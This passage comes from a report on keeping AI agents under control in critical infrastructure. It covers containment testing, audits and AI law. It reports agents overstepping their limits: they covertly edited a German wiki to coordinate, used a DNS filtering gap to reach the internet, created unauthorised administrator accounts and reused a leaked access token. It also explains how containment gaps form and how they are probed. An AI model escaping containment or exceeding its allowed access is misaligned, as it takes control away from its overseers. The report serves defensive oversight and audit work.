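OpenAI also had trouble with agents it allowed to read the internet but not write to it. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions* (2026) reports that, starting in May, agents doing timed web searches discovered they could edit a German programming wiki. They used it to coordinate. SiliconANGLE reports that they made roughly 17,000 posts under more than 3,700 names on the site, which had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. Reuters' *Open AI's rogue agents used more sites than known* (2026) reports that agents also used more than ten other websites, though this activity did not amount to hacking.

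By September OpenAI was detecting some escapes much faster, but it still had trouble stopping them. On 20 September, an agent in training was supposed to search only a stored copy of the web. It found a gap in the filtering of the Domain Name System (DNS), which looks up internet addresses, and used the gap to question an outside chatbot. Monitoring flagged the activity within 15 minutes, according to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026). But the automatic shutdown failed, and staff were unsure whether the run should have stopped. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* reports that staff stopped the run by hand about two and a half hours after a person acknowledged the alert.

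The training process already penalised this behaviour, but the penalty did not prevent the access, so the route itself had to be blocked. OpenAI has since added two independent blocks, either of which would have stopped it.

The public record of these incidents is probably incomplete. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that OpenAI kept quiet about the wiki for weeks. In a letter on 9 September, US Senator Richard Blumenthal (2026) asked the company to list every incident in which its agents had escaped containment. He cited an unnamed employee who had told Time magazine that related incidents "have been happening for a while".

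### What the incidents mean for operators

Most operators deploy models that someone else trained, so they are more likely to be harmed by a vendor's internal test than to run one that harms others. The training organisation SANS suggests checking whether an incident plan covers a breach caused by such a test, including whom to call, what to request and what the operator would owe its customers. Operators can also search public websites for their own leaked credentials and revoke any they find.

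The distributor could make the same mistakes in its own lab. It might let test agents use the package server that updates its live machines, or accept a contractor's word that a test network is offline.

The incidents are weaker evidence about how agents behave in ordinary use, because the models ran without many of the safeguards in commercial products and some used far more computation per task than customers can buy. In OpenAI's preliminary experiments, adding the instructions and software from its commercial coding agent cut attacks on out-of-scope infrastructure to less than 1% of the original rate. That result comes from the vendor, and an operator who disables safeguards for a realistic security test would lose some of the benefit.

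None of these incidents involved an attacker poisoning a model through an operator's live data, so they don't show how common such attacks are or whether reviewing the data would prevent them.

### Why separation is hard to keep

Defensive models need recent data because attackers change their methods. If the distributor holds data for 30 days and retrains monthly, a model's newest training examples are 30 days old when it goes live and 60 days old when the next version replaces it. A shorter hold would keep the model more current but leave less time to find poisoned data. For an urgent threat, the distributor could instead add a description of the attack to the model's instructions through a reviewed update.

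Vendors also want to learn from their customers' data. If a vendor trains one model on alerts from many customers, an intruder in one customer's network could influence the model that all of them use. The distributor's contract could forbid training on its data, but if every customer did this, the vendor would learn little about attacks on electricity grids. As a compromise, the distributor could share only examples it has reviewed and approved.

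Tests often need realistic connections, because an agent that has worked only with simulated switches may fail on real ones. But every real connection is also a possible way out of the lab. The distributor could connect the lab to a spare switch that controls nothing, and replay recorded traffic instead of using live traffic.

When a test needs the internet, testers should tell the agent what it may do there. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol took two unsanctioned actions in tests by the UK AI Security Institute, which had not explicitly told agents how they could use their open internet access. In one, the model reused an access token that another company's agent had left in public. Clear instructions might have helped, but they also need technical limits to enforce them.

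Even good separation can weaken over time. OpenAI notes that gaps often come from several seemingly unrelated changes over days or weeks. For example, an engineer might open a connection on Monday to fix a failed test, and a colleague might move a password into the lab on Thursday. Neither change would be serious alone. If every exception expired automatically, such combinations would be less likely.

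### Testing the boundary

To test outbound limits, the distributor can set up a server outside the lab and have a harmless program try to contact it from every test machine. The program should try direct connections, address lookups and requests through each service that the lab shares with other systems. The distributor can then check the outside server's log to see whether anything arrived. The program should also try to contact one permitted destination, because if that fails too, the other attempts may have failed only because the lab's network was down.

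With two layers of blocking, the tester has to switch off one at a time in an empty lab, because a working layer hides a fault in the other. If each layer had a gap on 2% of days and the faults were independent, both would have a gap on only 0.04% of days (0.02²). The faults would not be independent if both layers read their rules from the same file, because one mistake could open both.

Canary credentials, such as the fake administrator password in the agent's log, raise an alarm when used. The distributor can plant some in the lab that appear to open live systems, and others on live systems that appear to open the training account. Each credential should be different, so that an alarm shows where it came from.

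An unused canary key is weak evidence that an agent won't misuse keys. If an agent misused such a key in 1% of runs, the distributor would need about 300 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95). At a rate as low as that of Anthropic's breaches, it would need about 70,000 runs.

In an account review, staff list every account, including those that only software uses, and record its owner, its purpose and what it can reach. Saul recommends including the keys and roles that let one service act for another. Any account that works in both the lab and live operations fails the review. A program should compare the list with the approved one every day, because a quarterly review would be too slow. At OpenAI, agents created an unauthorised administrator account on 26 June, and staff found evidence of it on 5 July. Responders later removed 22 administrator accounts that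 agents had created.

### Proof of containment before a restart

Fixing a known fault is not enough. Before OpenAI's restart on 7 July, staff had blocked the routes to the internet that they had found, but agents got through by another route within about a day.

The company has since set itself a stricter standard. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that in August OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold while it tested the safeguards on smaller ones. After the September incident, it paused other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models until it had confirmed the fix and had itself attacked the system again.

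The distributor could require four results before it restarts a lab after an escape:

- **Known route:** a replay of the original escape fails with either layer of blocking switched off.
- **Other routes:** testers who did not design the fix spend a set period, such as three days, looking for another way out and find none.
- **Detection:** a staged escape raises an alarm within 15 minutes.
- **Shutdown:** the run stops automatically within another five minutes, even if nobody answers the alarm.

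The shutdown test should use a real training or test job, since a mechanism that stops a small demonstration may fail on a job spread over many machines. Someone not responsible for the test schedule should approve the restart, because the team waiting for results has a reason to accept weak evidence. If testers find another route, the lab stays closed and all four checks start again after the repair.

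## Auditing the whole set and ranking the controls by difficulty

The conditions for reopening a lab after an escape all depend on tests that somebody watches. Auditors often have to make do with less. Their evidence comes in three grades:

- **Written policy:** a document says what should happen.
- **Inspected configuration:** the auditor looks at how the live machines are set up.
- **Witnessed test:** the auditor watches someone try to make the control fail.

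The hypothetical distributor, for example, has a rule that its agent cannot cut a substation's data link without an engineer's approval. The policy is the rule's entry in the action catalogue. To inspect the configuration, the auditor reads the rule on the permission gate and checks that the network equipment accepts commands only from the software behind that gate. For a witnessed test, the auditor picks the time. A tester then requests a cut to a spare link without approval, and the auditor checks the switch's own log to confirm that the link stayed up.

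A control can appear sound in writing but fail in practice. Anthropic's test machines, for example, were described as offline in the instructions but were connected to the internet.

### How much a clean record proves

Suppose a control fails with probability p each time it is needed. The chance that it passes n tests in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which that chance drops to 5%:

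p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

After 12 drills without a failure, the upper bound on the fallback's failure rate is 22%. A fallback that failed 22% of the time would pass 12 drills in a row about once in 20 tries.

| Tests without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Time needed at one test a quarter | Time needed at ten tests a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 22% | 3 years | 2 days |
| 59 | 5% | 15 years | 6 days |
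| 299 | 1% | 75 years | 30 days |

The distributor can therefore learn a lot about how well its agent detects attacks by planting ten a day, but very little about its fallback from quarterly drills. Programs can test the gate with thousands of requests an hour. Human approval can be tested less often than detection but more often than the fallback. If the distributor planted one wrong request a week and the engineers refused all 52 in a year, the bound would be 5.6%. Planting more requests would tighten the bound, but the engineers would start to expect them.

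One failure in 12 drills raises the bound to 34%, and the distributor would need 93 drills with only one failure to reach the 5% that 59 clean ones would give. Strictly, fixing the fault resets the count to zero rather than just removing the failed drill, because a repaired control is a different control. A new model version also resets the count for any control that depends on how the model behaves.

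The formula holds only if the tests are independent. Twelve drills with the same shift on quiet Tuesday mornings are closer to one test than to 12, and one passed test rules out only failure rates above 95%. Varying the shift, season and scenario makes the drills more independent.

The formula also assumes that the tests resemble real attacks, but an attacker chooses which requests to send. Suppose the gate wrongly allows one in every 10,000 possible requests. A set of 299 random requests would miss the fault 97% of the time, and the distributor would then report a failure rate below 1%. An attacker who found the fault would keep sending the request that exploits it, and the gate would fail every time. NIST, NSA and CISA expect agents to find such weaknesses by themselves, so the gate could fail this way even without an attacker.

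When the number of cases is small, as with the 192 for the distributor's simplest gate, a program can check all of them, which solves the problem. Otherwise the auditor needs people to search for a way through, and should report who searched, for how long and with what access. "Three testers found no route in ten days" is useful, but no formula converts it into a failure rate.

### Testing the controls together

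If every incident required all seven controls, and each worked 95% of the time independently of the others, at least one would fail in about 30% of incidents (1 − 0.95⁷). In practice, several controls may fail at once because they share a login service, a network or a member of staff. Testing each control separately would not reveal this.

The auditor should therefore also run one combined exercise, such as switching off the distributor's login service during a simulated intrusion to see which controls still work. An analyst should still be able to stop the agent, the gate should refuse anything it can't identify, the log should record those refusals, and the fixed rules should take over the alerts. If the analyst needs the login service to reach the stop button, two controls that passed their individual tests have failed together.

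### Who can check what

The distributor can test its gate, fallback, override and log because it owns them. It can also test its lab and try to load a forged update on its own servers. It cannot inspect how the vendor trained the model, who had access to the training data, or whether the vendor's signing keys are all in one safe.

Much AI security research assumes transparent models, as Thapa and colleagues point out, while infrastructure operators depend on black-box products. In their grid scenario, it is unclear whether the vendor or the operator is responsible for the failure, so it is hard to say whom an auditor should examine.

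They also warn about "shadow AI", meaning AI tools that staff use without approval or security review. An audit covers only the systems on its list, so if an engineer pastes network diagrams into a public chatbot, none of the seven controls applies. An auditor should start by comparing the operator's list of AI systems with its purchasing records and its network traffic to known AI services.

### What the law compels

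Illinois became the first US state to require outside audits of AI developers when its governor signed a law on 6 July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) reports that the law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and the audit requirement a year later. The law applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using over 10²⁶ computing operations. Penalties go up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

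The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires these companies to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to hire an independent auditor every year. The audit covers only the section on frameworks and transparency reports, although Levi and colleagues describe it as covering the whole Act. It therefore excludes the duty to report serious incidents within 72 hours, which is in a different section.

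The framework has to describe how the company protects unreleased weights from unauthorised modification and how it manages the risk of a model getting around oversight during internal use. The audits should therefore touch on the vendor's side of authenticated updates and training separation. But each company writes its own framework, which only has to address the risk of a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. Most outages at a regional distributor would be far below those thresholds.

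The Act also does not specify how strong an auditor's evidence must be. Auditors must assess the company's "internal controls" in detail, but the Act does not define that term, and its audit provisions do not expressly require auditors to inspect a machine or watch a test. Some audits may therefore review only written policies.

New York's legislature passed a similar audit requirement in its RAISE Act, but it was removed during months of negotiations heavily influenced by industry, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026).

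California has so far regulated the auditors. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) gives the text of a law, signed on 9 September, that requires a state agency to set criteria by 1 January 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations". The law says that nobody has to hire one to develop, deploy or operate AI, but it may still influence operators through the courts. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed a recognised standard is relevant evidence, though not conclusive.

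A companion law sets up a public register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029, as CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) explains. From that date, only registered auditors may sell or carry out the audits the law covers. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told CIO Dive that the two laws are a first step towards a system in which more audits are required or expected.

The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission direct powers over providers of general-purpose models, which many agents run on. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce requests for documents, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, and demand access to the model, including its source code. It can require a provider to fix, restrict or withdraw a model, and can fine the provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with €20 billion in turnover,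 that is up to €600 million, so the maximum fine is much larger than in Illinois. But the Commission doesn't have to examine any particular model, whereas the Illinois audits are annual.

Article 43 of the AI Act lets the provider of a high-risk AI system assess its own compliance, even when the system counts as a safety component of critical infrastructure. The NIS2 directive provides for more outside checking. Under Article 32, national authorities can inspect essential organisations, including large electricity distributors, and order independent security audits. The authorities could ask to see a switch-off drill, though the directive doesn't require them to.

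Six AI companies signed the voluntary White House accord of 29 September 2026 (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes four layers: controls inside the company, an internal team that checks them, an external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives the reports. The outside evaluator is supposed to assess whether the controls work as intended, which is closer to a test than anything the Illinois audit provisions specify. But the accord names no common auditor or testing method, and the companies will develop the standards among themselves.

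| Text | Whom it binds | What it compels | From when | Does it reach operators? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois audit law | Large developers of the biggest models | A yearly independent audit | 1 January 2028 | No |
| California SB 813 | A state agency | Criteria for designating auditors | By 1 January 2028 | Only as evidence in lawsuits |
| California AB 1405 | AI auditors | Registration and independence rules | 1 January 2029 | Only in their choice of auditor |
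| EU AI Act, model rules | Providers of general-purpose models | Documents, access and corrections on demand | Enforceable since 2 August 2026 | No, if they only use the model |
| EU NIS2 directive | Essential organisations | Inspections and security audits, none specific to AI | National laws were due by October 2024 | Yes |
| White House accord | Six AI companies | Nothing legally enforceable | Signed 29 September 2026 | No |

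Operators can still benefit from audits of their vendors. An Illinois developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving the report. The distributor could read the published copy before renewing its contract and ask about every deviation the auditor found. It could also add to the contract a right to see the redacted parts that concern its own model.

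### Independence, access and secrecy

An auditor whose income depends on a good result is a weak check. Illinois forbids a developer and its auditor from having a financial interest in each other, and forbids payment that depends on the findings. California also forbids such payment for its designated organisations, which must be free of the audited company's control. CalMatters' page shows that an earlier draft of the register law would have barred auditors from taking a job with the company for 12 months after an audit. The enacted version restricts job-seeking only while auditors are taking part in the audit, so they can still hope to be hired afterwards.

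For the distributor, independence also means the auditor did not sell, install or configure the agent. A security firm that wrote the action catalogue will have trouble noticing what it left out.

Access determines what an independent auditor can find. Illinois entitles the auditor to all reasonably necessary materials, including unredacted ones, but the company may require the auditor to read them on company premises and take no copies or notes. These limits protect trade secrets and security, but they make the findings harder for anyone else to check. The audit report must at least state its method and the nature of the information reviewed. Scope also limits what an audit can find. For example, the outside researchers who investigated OpenAI's agents after the Hugging Face attack did not assess the company's planned fixes.

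A full audit report is also useful to an intruder, because it lists what doesn't work. Illinois lets companies redact for security reasons if they describe what kind of information they removed and why, and it exempts the unredacted report from freedom-of-information requests. The distributor could do something similar by publishing how many drills it held and passed, while its regulator reads the details on site. If it published only "we have a tested fallback", customers would learn almost nothing, and its secrets would be no safer.

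### How many organisations have these controls

No public survey or audit seems to have counted how many operators have all seven controls. The closest is the small theCUBE Research study that Faye reports, which covers only parts of the set. In that study, none of the 19 organisations with agents in production let them take high-risk actions alone. Even if those 19 were a random sample, the formula above gives an upper bound of 15% for the share of such organisations that allow it.

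Krista Case, who leads theCUBE's security work, says that organisations are relying on human approval to govern what agents do. If so, many of them depend on a control they have little evidence for beyond their own word. A leader's survey answer is weaker evidence than a written policy, which an auditor can at least read.

It is also unclear how many organisations should have the controls. National Law Review's *U.S. and Allies Release “Careful Adoption” Guidance for Agentic AI* (2026) cites a Deloitte report that 23% of companies use AI agents, while 74% of security leaders told Strike48 they had deployed them. The two surveys asked different people about different kinds of work. CIO Dive reports that many companies already pay for voluntary AI audits, but gives no figure.

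A better survey would ask for dates and results, because such questions are harder to answer carelessly. For example, it would replace "Do you have a fallback?" with "When did you last run a full shift without the AI, and what went wrong?"

### Ranking the seven controls

How hard a control is to enforce depends on whether an outsider can observe it, whether anyone can test it safely, whether it decays unnoticed, and how much it reduces speed or performance. The table gives each control a score from 0 (easy) to 2 (hard) on each question. The scores apply to the case where a vendor trains the model and the distributor runs it on its own servers. They are judgements based on the evidence for each control, and a difference of one point means little.

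| Control | Can an outsider observe it? | Can anyone test it safely? | Does it decay unnoticed? | Does it cost speed or performance? | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human override | 1: the stop button is visible, the approver's attention is not | 1: planted requests work, but only in small numbers | 2: approval turns into habit | 2: every approval adds delay | 6 |
| Separate training and testing | 2: the vendor's training is out of sight | 1: the distributor can attack its own lab but not the vendor's | 2: small exceptions add up | 1: data is older and tests are less realistic | 6 |
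| Fallback without AI | 0: anyone can watch a drill | 1: a real attack may come during one | 2: skills and staffing fade between drills | 1: staff must stay trained for work the AI usually does | 4 |
| Bar on self-modification | 1: files have an approved hash, memory does not | 0: testers can alter a copy | 1: the agent's notes build up | 2: a frozen agent falls behind attackers | 4 |
| Limits on actions | 0: an auditor can read the rules and send requests | 0: testers can use a copy of the gate | 2: asset lists go out of date and passwords spread | 1: the gate blocks some useful actions | 3 |
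| Authenticated updates | 0: anyone with the public key can check | 0: a spare machine can receive forged files | 1: the emergency route becomes routine | 1: staged rollout takes days | 2 |
| Tamper-evident logs | 0: outside witnesses hold the hashes | 0: testers can delete entries from a copy | 1: new software may leave gaps | 0: microseconds per entry | 1 |

The log, the update checks and the gate have the three lowest totals. All three are mostly software, and an operator can test them automatically. This suggests that an operator with little time should get them right first, since it has no good excuse for lacking them.

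### Are updates and training separation the hardest?

Authenticating updates and separating training from live operations are arguably the two hardest controls. Both depend on a vendor whose work the operator cannot see, and a vendor's mistake reaches every customer at once.

The difficulty of authenticating updates depends on where the model runs. On the distributor's own servers, authentication is one of the easiest controls to enforce. If the vendor hosts the model, an outsider can't confirm which version is running, the distributor can't test the check by sending the vendor's cloud a forged file, and a change may go unnoticed. The difficulty score would then rise from 2 to 7, higher than any in the table. Hardware attestation would lower it where vendors offer it. Authentication isn't meant to remove the serious risk that a genuine update contains a backdoor.

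Training separation belongs near the top of the ranking. Better access for auditors would help, but less than the table implies, because secrecy is only part of the difficulty. OpenAI had complete access to its own research network and blocked the routes it knew about, but agents were back on the internet within about a day.

The approval part of human override is much harder to audit than the shutdown part. An auditor can test a shutdown in an afternoon by watching whether any of the agent's commands still take effect. To test approval, the auditor has to find out whether the engineer would have refused a bad request, and people check more carefully when an auditor is watching. The evidence on what they do unobserved is discouraging, with fewer than one in seven of Anthropic's paid testers refusing a plainly dangerous command.

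Training separation and human override tie in the table, so the order depends on how the criteria are weighted. If observability counts double, training separation ranks first, 8 points to 7. If cost counts double, human override ranks first by the same margin. A regulator or an insurer would probably double observability, because it has to judge from outside. For the distributor, meaningful approval looks harder. The distributor can rebuild a lab from a known copy and have a program probe the boundary every night, but an engineer has to consider each request carefully, and attention fades over months without a bad one.
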